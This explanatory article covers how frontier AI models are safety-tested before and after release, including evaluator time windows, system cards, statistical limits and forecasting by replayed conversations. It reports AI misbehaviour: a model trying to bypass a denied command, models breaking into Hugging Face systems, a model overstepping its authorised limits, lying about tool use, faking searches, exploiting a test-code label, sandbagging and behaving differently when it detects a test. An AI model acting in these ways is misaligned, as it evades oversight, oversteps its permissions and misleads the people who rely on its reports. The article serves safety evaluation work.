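# Safety testing before and after the release of frontier AI models: how to tell which has happened, and what it means for users

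## What it means for testing to be finished before release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September 2026 and published the safety test results the same day in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without such a report. Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before launch and that a report was "forthcoming", according to *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025).

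Both are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability when released. Their developers test them for danger before putting them on sale, and each developer largely decides for itself which tests to run, when to stop and what to publish. Customers and officials see only the launch and the published documents. Both companies claimed to have tested before release, but only OpenAI gave outsiders anything on release day that they could use to check the claim.

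### The tests and the testers

A capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as helping to make a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. In one, OpenAI gave Astra 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Each question came with four to ten statements, and Astra got credit only if it picked all the true statements and no false ones. Human virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its warning level at 31%, roughly the score that separates the top fifth of those virologists from the rest, and Astra scored 55.78%.

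A high score there is bad news, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary user could get the same help. Safeguard tests measure whether the protections around a model, such as refusals and filters, hold when people try to misuse it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, sent harmful and harmless requests to a version of Astra with its protections on. The model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones.

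Developers also test the model's own conduct for harm that no user asked for. In one test, a second model denies the tested model permission to run a command, and testers check whether the tested model tries to get around the denial. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never tried.

Most of the results in the Astra card come from OpenAI's own staff. External evaluators supplied the rest: SecureBio, the security lab Irregular, four private firms that looked for ways around the safeguards, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute's American counterpart signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*.

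Outside evaluators bring specialist knowledge and new ways of testing a model, but they work largely on the developer's terms. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found no common standard for how evaluators and companies deal with each other. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

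The public learns about this testing through the system card, the developer's public report on a model's tests and safeguards, which Google and some others call a model card. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) treats such documents as part of how a model becomes publicly answerable. However, they are incomplete. OpenAI's account of Astra's safeguards summarises an internal report whose full text the company withholds, partly because attackers could use the details, and NPR notes that cards can give little detail about how testers reached their results.

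### Defining finished testing

Testing is finished before release when the developer has run the tests its safety framework requires on the version it is about to release and has judged the results.

A model is released when people outside the developer and its testers can first use it, whatever the developer calls that stage. A preview is a release that the developer labels experimental or limited, so a model that begins as a preview is released on the day the preview opens, even if general availability (the stage at which any customer can use the model on ordinary terms) comes later. The label matters because developers use it to decide when to publish. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 16 April, Google put off its detailed technical report until after general availability, although people outside the company had been using the model for about three weeks.

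It also matters which version of the model was tested. Developers save versions, called checkpoints, repeatedly during training, and testers may receive a different checkpoint from the one customers get. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the UK institute received "an early snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) therefore records whether the final rounds of testing used the same version that the developer released.

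Testing a different checkpoint is sometimes appropriate. SecureBio also worked with a "helpful-only" Astra, a version made to answer biology requests that the public model would refuse, because refusals can hide a model's capabilities. Results from such a version err towards caution, but they cannot replace a safeguard test on the release version, because the helpful-only version lacks the refusals.

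The list of required tests comes from the developer's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. The nonprofit evaluator METR compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contained capability thresholds, and nine set out when or how often the company would test. Cohere's and NVIDIA's had neither, so an outsider would struggle to tell from those documents what the company had to do to finish testing. Frameworks that set a timetable typically include tests during training and after release too, so "finished" refers only to the tests due before release.

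### Run, judged and published

People who ask whether a company tested a model may want to know whether it ran the tests before release, whether it judged the results acceptable, or whether it published the results by release. The answers can differ for the same model.

Google says it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release but had not published the results by then. A late report is therefore weak evidence of late testing. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants outside assessors to give it time to fix what they find before they publish. A short delay may protect users, because attackers can exploit a weakness in a safeguard until it is fixed. It also gives the company some control over when bad news appears.

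A card published promptly does not prove that every tester had finished. The UK institute examined whether humans could still monitor Astra by reading its reasoning, but could not complete the part in which the model acts on longer tasks. OpenAI disclosed this gap in the card and reported the work separately from the assessments under its safety framework. The gap therefore does not make Astra's testing unfinished on the definition above, though a cautious buyer might still count it against the model. Published figures can also change. On 22 September, nineteen days after release, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health test because it had misconfigured the original run.

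Whether a model's test results are acceptable for release is a matter of judgment, though companies and journalists speak of a model "passing" its safety tests as if there were a fixed pass mark. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* instead defines two levels of capability: High, for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for those that could open new ones. OpenAI commits not to release a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development.

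OpenAI's leadership decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient for release. As the company explained when it updated the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group first reviews the safeguards and can recommend release, further evaluation or stronger protections, and a committee of the board oversees the leadership's decision. Reaching a threshold sets conditions on a release but does not forbid it. For example, Astra reached the Critical level for cyberattacks and still went on sale, with OpenAI restricting access to the model's most advanced cyber capabilities.

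The company also uses judgement earlier, when it decides whether a model has reached a threshold. One of Astra's biology tests had a warning level of 80%. Astra answered 63.33% of the questions correctly but refused many of the others. When OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, because the model might have known it, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI took this more cautious reading, which put Astra above the warning level. For some of its harder biology tests, OpenAI conceded that setting any threshold was difficult, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. In August 2026, before it had settled on the Critical level, OpenAI could report in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* only that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities.

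Saying that a model passed, then, means that people at the company looked at the results and decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. Someone with the same results could reasonably have decided otherwise. An outsider can ask who made the decision and on what grounds.

### The four cases

Releases fall into four cases, based on the timing of the testing and the publication of its results. The examples in the table all use an invented developer, Harrow, which releases its model to customers on 2 March.

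| Case | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Finished and published by release | Harrow completes its required tests on 20 February, approves the results and posts them on 2 March. |
| Finished but published later | Harrow completes and approves the same tests on 20 February, but posts the dated results on 13 April. |
| Unfinished at release | Harrow announces on 2 March that its required biology tests will run for another two weeks. |
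| No public evidence either way | Harrow posts nothing about testing and does not reply when journalists ask. |

The cases describe when testing was finished and published, not how good it was. A developer that finishes testing and publishes on release day may have run a thin set of tests and judged the results laxly, and one that publishes late may have done careful work. A model can also move from one case to another as evidence arrives. If it launches without a report, a dated card that names the version tested can later show that the developer finished testing before release. A spokesperson's statement that testing took place is also some evidence, but outsiders cannot check it.

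A model whose testing was unfinished at release is different from one with no public evidence either way, and calling both "untested" hides that difference. For example, when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025, it had not publicly disclosed any safety testing, and its representatives did not respond to questions from Fortune (2025) about whether a system card existed or would appear. xAI may have tested the model fully, partly or not at all.

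The other release is GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI launched on 5 March 2026 together with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Only the Thinking model had a system card. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, infers that Pro had no safety evaluations "to our best knowledge", a qualification the title omits. The inference may be right, but the missing card shows only that OpenAI did not publish one.

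Treating the two cases alike would also be unfair to candid developers. A company that admits its biology tests need two more weeks would get the same label as one that refuses to answer, and would have good reason to keep quiet next time. Users who know that the biology tests are still running also know which risk is open and roughly when to check again, which they can't learn from a developer's silence. That silence isn't reassuring, and the developer should still answer the question, but claiming that testing was unfinished requires separate evidence.

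### Finished against a stated list

No developer can test everything a model might do, because people will bring requests, tools and combinations of tasks that no tester thought of. OpenAI calls its capability results for Astra a "lower bound" because other prompts, further training or longer runs could bring out abilities that its testers never saw. In one hacking test, Astra never attacked the decoy targets that OpenAI had planted, but OpenAI cautions that this does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real use.

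Thieves could steal a model, or staff could misuse it, before the public has heard of it. For this reason, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* describes testing before release as probably necessary but not sufficient.

Tests also go out of date. In the Astra card, OpenAI retired two biology tests and introduced three new ones. It dropped one partly because some checkpoints had found a clue in the test's code. OpenAI had not given the model the number of right answers to each question, but those checkpoints inferred from a label containing "single_true" that there was only one. A developer that had finished testing against the old list would have relied on a result that OpenAI no longer considers worth collecting.

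Testing can only be finished against a stated list of risks, and developers' lists differ. In METR's comparison, Meta's framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Google DeepMind's covered those areas along with nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation, automated machine-learning research and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Each company could truthfully claim to have finished testing, though they had looked for different dangers. Even a single company's list may be spread across several documents. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework overlaps with a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is a public summary for the European Union's code of practice. A developer with a short list can truthfully say it finished early, but its customers will still know little about the risks it left off.

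## How a developer finishes testing before a launch, and how long it takes

A developer can settle its list of risks long before it has a model to release, but it does most of the heavy testing near the end of development. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, outlines its members' practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Companies vary the order of the steps and often run several tests at once.

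### Setting thresholds and watching the training

The developer first decides which abilities would be too dangerous to release without safeguards. It then asks experts how the harm would happen, so it knows what to test. If the developer worries that a novice could make a biological weapon, the cheapest check is to compare the new model's biology scores with those of an older model it already considers safe. If the new model scores higher, testers can pick one obstacle that stops novices, such as a lack of laboratory skill, and see whether the model lets them overcome it. In the most realistic and most expensive test, novices attempt a safe imitation of the whole task, some with the model's help and some without.

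Testers may pick the wrong obstacle, since a model that is no use for thinking up a new weapon might still help someone make a known one. Developers also find it easier to set thresholds for harms they can measure. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm would be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instant or impossible to undo. OpenAI created a separate research category for risks that did not yet meet these criteria, such as a model copying itself without human help or deliberately doing badly on tests. It could therefore finish every test its thresholds required without finding out whether a model would do either.

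Thresholds also become outdated. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds in it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Much of the framework dated from 2023.

Once training starts, the developer runs quick automated tests to see whether the model is improving faster than expected. It also has to choose which training runs to examine more closely, and some companies skip models trained with less than a set amount of computing power unless they specialise in a worrying area such as biological data. Early scores can mislead, because a model may do badly on a benchmark before fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how it responds. A surprisingly low score can also mean that the test is faulty or that the model is underperforming on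 purpose.

Leaving the serious tests until training ends is also risky. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. Two months later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

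### Testing the version that will go on sale

At some point the developer has to stop changing the model, or testers will spend their time on a version customers never get. The version it settles on is called the release candidate. Freezing the model early gives testers more time with it, but the developer gives up late improvements.

Many developers keep adjusting a model after safety testing has begun. In the company survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Google DeepMind reported "very minor" fine-tuning changes between the Gemini 3.1 Pro it tested and the one it released, and acknowledged that the summary in the model card did not mention them. The changes may well have been harmless, but readers of the card had no reason to ask about them. In the same survey, OpenAI described a better arrangement for GPT-5.5. Outside assessors received early checkpoints and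 then the final launch candidates, so they could start before the model was finished and still check what customers would get.

Testers next try to get the best performance they can from the model, because attackers will do the same. They give it tools and repeated attempts, and sometimes test a version that refuses less. When GPT-5.5 refused requests during cyber tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testers switched to a version that refused less often. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens (small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. OpenAI reported in the model's system card that GPT-5.5 completed the attack once in ten attempts. Performance was still improving as testers approached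 the token limit.

The model might have succeeded more often with a larger budget. Someone has to decide when to stop spending, and a developer that stops early has a conflict of interest because a low score makes the model easier to release.

Testers attack the safeguards once they know roughly what the model can do, because a more capable model needs stronger protection. They can attack the model alone or the whole product, including the filters around it. In the biological tests of GPT-5.5, persistent experts got the model itself to fail. A separate filter identified the most serious of these attacks, and OpenAI reported that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity attack the testers had found. Attackers may still find a method the testers missed.

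The result also holds only for the configuration that the testers attacked, and one model can go on sale in several configurations. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and made it available the next day to software developers who build it into their own products. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), the company then updated the system card to describe the additional safeguards.

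### Letting outsiders in, deciding and publishing

Before launch, the developer also decides which outsiders may test the model, how much they may see and for how long. Many outside testers can only send requests and read the replies, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Access to the model's internal workings can reveal abilities that ordinary questioning misses, but it raises the risk that someone leaks or copies the technology.

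Developers vary widely in how they work with outside testers, according to their answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey. Google switched off the filters relevant to each outside tester's subject. OpenAI gave the UK institute prototype safeguards and unpublished details of how its monitoring works, which made weaknesses easier to find. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, commissioned no outside tests. OpenAI and Google both have final control over what their own cards include about an evaluator's findings.

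The developer then reviews all the results and decides whether to proceed. OpenAI now does this more than once for each model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, staff train and test the model in isolated environments. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally people outside the company get access. OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage, and a model needs a safety review before it can move to the next.

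Several reviews are better than one at the end, because they let the company stop before it has promised customers a date. However, OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so the group might not examine every one. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to overrule the group. The institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without executive approval.

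Companies have some ways to protect their safety judgements from commercial pressure. Most keep the people who assess a model separate from those who build it, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Some also write down their scoring rules before a test begins, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the result.

The developer publishes the results last and must choose how much detail to give without helping attackers. Published reports can also contain mistakes. The self-improvement section of the GPT-5.5 card opened with the finding that "GPT-5.4 Thinking", the earlier model, had not reached the High threshold. A reader would expect a verdict on GPT-5.5 there, and the sentence looks like a leftover from the previous card.

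### How long evaluators have had

Developers can run the automated comparisons within days. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that a closer test of one dangerous ability takes a few days to a couple of weeks after testers receive the model, or longer if they find something unexpected. Trials in which novices attempt a whole task are so expensive that companies may run them only occasionally, not for every model. A developer that has its tests ready and finds nothing unexpected could therefore finish in two or three weeks.

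External evaluators often get less time. The table draws on miclchen's compilation of public statements. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked the results, so it is safer to check a figure in the original system card or evaluator's report before relying on it.

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | First checkpoint 28 days before release; three weeks of work |
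| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access 7 days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days, from 13 November |
| | CAISI | One week, including at least 2–3 days of attacks on the model |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
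| | CAISI | One week |
| | Apollo Research | First checkpoint 12 days before release; no formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, 2–9 April |

Only some companies and evaluators publish these dates, so the table may not represent the industry. Evaluators need time to set up and to write up their findings, so access seven days before a launch doesn't mean seven days of testing.

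It is unclear whether outside testers get much less time now than they did for GPT-4. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before it released that model, but it did not state how long each expert had access. Short windows date back at least to September 2024, when METR had six days with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Among the recent models, GPT-5 had the longest documented window.

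The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. The word "appropriate" leaves room for exceptions, although Charnock and colleagues at one point call this a requirement. The UK institute's work on Opus 4.5 and SecureBio's on GPT-5.5 each took eight days, which include at most six weekdays, less than a third of the 20 in the code. The institute spent three working days on Opus 4.6, or 15% of the 20.

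Companies' own answers also suggest that most evaluators' access is too short. The Future of Life Institute asked companies for the longest period of continuous access they had given any external evaluator before release. Two chose "more than two weeks" rather than "more than three weeks" or "more than five", so the evaluator with the longest access at each apparently had no more than 15 weekdays.

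GPT-5 came closest. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR therefore had up to 20 weekdays before release, counting 10 July, but public information does not show whether it kept its access throughout.

METR had 28 days' notice, but OpenAI had only the six days between the preliminary results and the launch to act on METR's findings, unless METR had raised a problem earlier. Because those six days included a weekend, only three were full working days. In that time a company can postpone a launch, tighten a filter or restrict who gets access, but it probably can't retrain the model and test it again, since a single careful test may take two weeks. A comparison of evaluators' testing windows therefore needs the date of the first results as well as the date of first access.

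### What a short window costs

Evaluators who have one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. They can run tests they already have, but they usually lack the time to design new ones, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or repeat a test that broke. This makes them more likely to miss a dangerous ability, and it can also lead them to overstate one, because they have less chance to repeat a test with a worrying result and discover that the result was a fluke.

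Apollo Research had little time to test Claude Opus 4.6 before its launch. Apollo specialises in scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims and hides them from the people in charge of it. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and it said its actual testing time was shorter than the gap before the launch on 5 February. Apollo expected further experiments to take significant time to develop, and it chose to give no formal assessment "at this stage". Anthropic disclosed this in the system card and released the model on schedule.

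Apollo's decision left buyers without a specialist's conclusion on whether Opus 4.6 might deceive its users, but it does not count as a finding against the model. Apollo could have run its existing tests and published a reassuring page, which many readers would have taken as clearance. By declining, it at least let readers know that this conclusion was missing. Other evaluators with a week for testing may be less frank, particularly if they hope to be invited to test the next model.

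In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days with a model instead of weeks. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give evaluators access voluntarily and that "you have to stay on their good side". He attributed the short testing periods and limited access to that dependence.

Shortages of computing power make a short testing window worse. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer caps the number of requests it will accept, so they soon reach the cap and can't run large tests before the launch. The companies that answered the survey question on limits said they gave evaluators a higher allowance than ordinary customers but still capped it. An evaluator who wants to give a model 100 million tokens for each of ten attempts, as the UK institute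 did, needs a large allowance as well as a week to run the test.

Some tests also need materials that a tester may not be able to get in time, even with enough money. Axios described one evaluation company's plan for a harder cyber test, which would require buying details of unpublished software flaws. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and foreign governments bid for the same ones.

Too little time also affects who does the analysis. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they were first given two days on site and eventually had six. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Although they were investigating an incident, evaluators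 who have a week to test a release candidate and a mass of model output to review face the same temptation to rely on agents.

### The developers' case for short windows

Developers argue that better tools let them do the same work faster. By April 2025 there were reports that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews sharply since GPT-4. Its head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI also said it increasingly updates models without fully retraining them, which requires tests that can keep up with the updates.

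A few days of automated comparisons can be reasonable for a small update. If the new version barely differs from one the company has already tested thoroughly, it may learn most of what it needs to know from them. But automation speeds up tests that already exist, and in the Opus 4.6 case Apollo had yet to build the experiments it needed. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, accepts that automated tests often don't give full insight into a model and that work with human experts takes longer.

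Evaluators given a long testing window may also end up reporting on a version that is never released. Charnock and colleagues, who favour longer access, concede that a model may change considerably over 20 business days. Evaluators can reduce this problem by building and debugging their tests on an early checkpoint, then rerunning the important ones on the launch candidate, as the GPT-5.5 arrangement shows.

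A harder objection to answer is that outside testing takes up staff time, creates security risks and may delay a release while competitors continue with theirs. Companies would reduce some of this burden if they agreed standard terms with evaluators and gave one person the job of dealing with them, as other industries do. The delay would remain, and a company that waits alone bears all of it. That helps explain why companies keep testing windows short, but it gives customers no reason to trust the results more.

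Outside testing also depends on whether evaluators are available. According to OpenAI's survey answers, METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked capacity and partly because it was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment. If this is right, a later launch date alone would not have produced a METR report on the model.

Developers can also point out that they can change or withdraw a model that runs on their own servers. The Frontier Model Forum allows for companies to put strong safeguards in place first and finish detailed assessments during a limited release. But the Forum cautions that being able to reverse a release mainly helps with harms that build up gradually and does little against sudden, severe ones. If required tests are still running during the limited release, testing is unfinished.

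Some evaluators would rather avoid the rush before launch. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI has moved some way towards this view. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reported that OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November 2026 with Apollo, METR and two other groups to work inside the company, and that Apollo's team of six will stay for four months.

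These assessments focus on training and internal use, so they don't replace tests of each release candidate. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on security or commercial grounds and choose which employees Apollo speaks to. Even so, a company that can host six outsiders for four months will find it harder to argue that a second or third week of testing before a launch is impractical.

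Short testing windows are therefore reasonable for minor updates and for tests that evaluators have already built, but hard to justify when a model is much more capable than the last one or when early results raise a question that needs a new experiment. Evaluators can't know in advance which launches will need one, so a sensible schedule would keep some days free after the first results arrive.

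### When tests stopped a launch

Tests can change a launch, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra, the intended successor to GPT-6 Astra. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release it planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI said in its November account of its reviews that it held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

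OpenAI restricted access to GPT-6 Astra to keep its cyber abilities from attackers. The same remedy would help less with the newer model, because a model that oversteps its instructions may do so for any customer, including a careful one who gives it access to email or company files.

Scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* generally approved of the decision. Andrea Baronchelli, of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone debated it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, also welcomed the decision, but did not want such choices to rest solely on a company's voluntary process. He warned that training the model until it does better on the same tests would not prove that OpenAI had fixed the underlying problem.

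The case is good evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can stop it from launching a model on schedule. It is weaker evidence of what standard a model must meet. Barez noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation, and Baronchelli said the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. People outside the company therefore can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, or how much better it would have to do before OpenAI released it.

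## What tests before release can show, and what only real use reveals

GPT-6.1 Astra's faults appeared in OpenAI's own tests, before any customer had used the model. Other faults are too rare for testers to see, or appear only in situations that testers never set up, so a model can pass every required test and still fail thousands of people after release.

### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose testers hold 10,000 conversations with a model and it never gives dangerous advice. It may still do so, but too rarely for the testers to have seen it. If the model fails in a proportion p of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians conventionally set this chance to 5% and solve for p, which gives about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which here is about 3 in 10,000 conversations.

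If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. At that rate, it would fail about 30,000 times in 100 million conversations.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |

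The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the clean tests alone can't show that.

The formula also holds only if the tests are independent of each other and representative of real use. Ten thousand rewordings of the same 100 questions may provide little more information than 100 tests, for which the bound is 3%. Unrepresentative tests are a worse problem, because running more of them doesn't help. Suppose 1% of conversations are in a language the testers never tried, and the model fails in a tenth of those. It would fail 100,000 times in 100 million conversations, more than three times the maximum the formula gives. The testers could run a million tests in other languages without seeing a failure.

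Ordinary conversations seldom go wrong, so developers often test models on difficult ones to find weaknesses faster. The failure rate on these tests is therefore not a direct measure of the failure rate in real use. When OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude 4 models in deliberately difficult settings, it cautioned readers against treating the results as directly representative of real-world misbehaviour.

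A test also becomes less informative when the developer uses it to guide training. The blogger nostalgebraist made this point about the Claude 4 system card, which describes running the same tests on many snapshots of a model and adjusting the training in response. If Anthropic kept adjusting until the model passed enough tests, the released model was bound to pass most of them. The card doesn't state that Anthropic used this stopping rule; nostalgebraist inferred it. The worry is still reasonable for any developer with no fresh tests left for the final version.

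### Replaying old conversations with a new model

One way to make tests representative is to take them from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this at OpenAI on four releases in the GPT-5 series (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026).

The researchers took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, removed identifying details and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then wrote the next reply. An automated audit searched the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed yet. Another model, working from fixed instructions, checked each reply for 20 known kinds, such as hateful content or lying about the results of a tool. The researchers used the share of replies with each fault to forecast how often it would occur after release. Once the new model was released, they ran the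 same checks on real conversations with it and compared the results with the forecast. They analysed about 1.3 million real conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

These are some of the hits and misses for GPT-5.4, which followed GPT-5.2. The figures are faults per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
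| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the strongest evidence for the method. Lying about tools more than tripled between the two models, and the forecast from replayed conversations matched this almost exactly. The last row covers the model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and the researchers accept that errors of this size limit how far the method can currently be relied on. Most forecasts were much closer, typically within a factor of two to five of the real rate across three of the releases.

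The researchers compared their forecasts from replays with forecasts from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods covered 13 cases in which a fault became at least 1.5 times more or less common. Forecasts from the replays were correct about the direction of change in 12 of these cases, compared with seven for the Challenging Prompts. Across all 27 comparable cases, including those with small changes, the replay forecasts were correct in 20 and the Challenging Prompts forecasts in 16.

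Difficult prompts can miss failures that occur in real use. GPT-5.4 had a failure rate of 0.0% on the difficult prompts about non-violent crime, but in real use it helped with such requests in 11.4 of every 100,000 replies. The researchers' best estimate of that rate from the prompts was 0.7 per 100,000 replies, while the replays gave an estimate of 12.0.

The replays were no more accurate overall than an even simpler forecast, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. They came closer for 11 of the 20 faults but were no better on the overall statistical score. Among the 11 faults whose rates changed substantially, the replays came closer for eight. Developers most want to know about these faults, but they can't tell in advance which ones they will be.

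The researchers also registered only their first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release, and that set did not beat either rival method by a statistically reliable margin. They then made the replays more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. They later corrected errors in the comparison figures, so they do not treat their final advantage over the difficult prompts as confirmed.

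Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the real ChatGPT, rather than from changes in what people asked. Without those differences, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. That suggests engineers can improve the method, but the method is harder to apply when a model can edit files or send messages, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For coding work, the researchers had a second model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original code and past responses, a model acting as judge could pick out the real run only about half the time, as it would by guessing.

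Williams and colleagues describe other limits. The checks depend on a grading model, and some forms of deception show up only if the tested model's written reasoning reveals its intentions. New features or events can change what users ask for. The figures also leave out business accounts, conversations with attached files and software that uses the model through OpenAI's programming interface, so a company using the model in those ways can't assume the rates apply to it.

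Simulations and audits are both likely to miss very rare faults. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. After release, the researchers audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour, but this ruled out only faults more common than about one in 35,000 conversations. The 3/n formula would give a much lower rate, but it applies only if testers notice every failure. The researchers assumed that their audit would reliably catch a new fault only if it appeared at least ten times.

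Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can run a rougher version of the test on public ones. The researchers used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, to predict which of two models would do better, and they were right 64% of the time. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. Because WildChat contains only ChatGPT conversations and the study covered only OpenAI's models, the public data may work less well for other companies' models.

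### Models that recognise a test

Replaying real conversations also helps because they don't look like tests. Models can often recognise a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves better when it detects a test can pass and then behave worse in ordinary use.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to read transcripts and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests, and mislabeled only 5.4% of real conversations as tests. Clues that a transcript came from a test included exam-style questions and requests to save an answer in a file called solution.py. On all three of the study's measures of awareness, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

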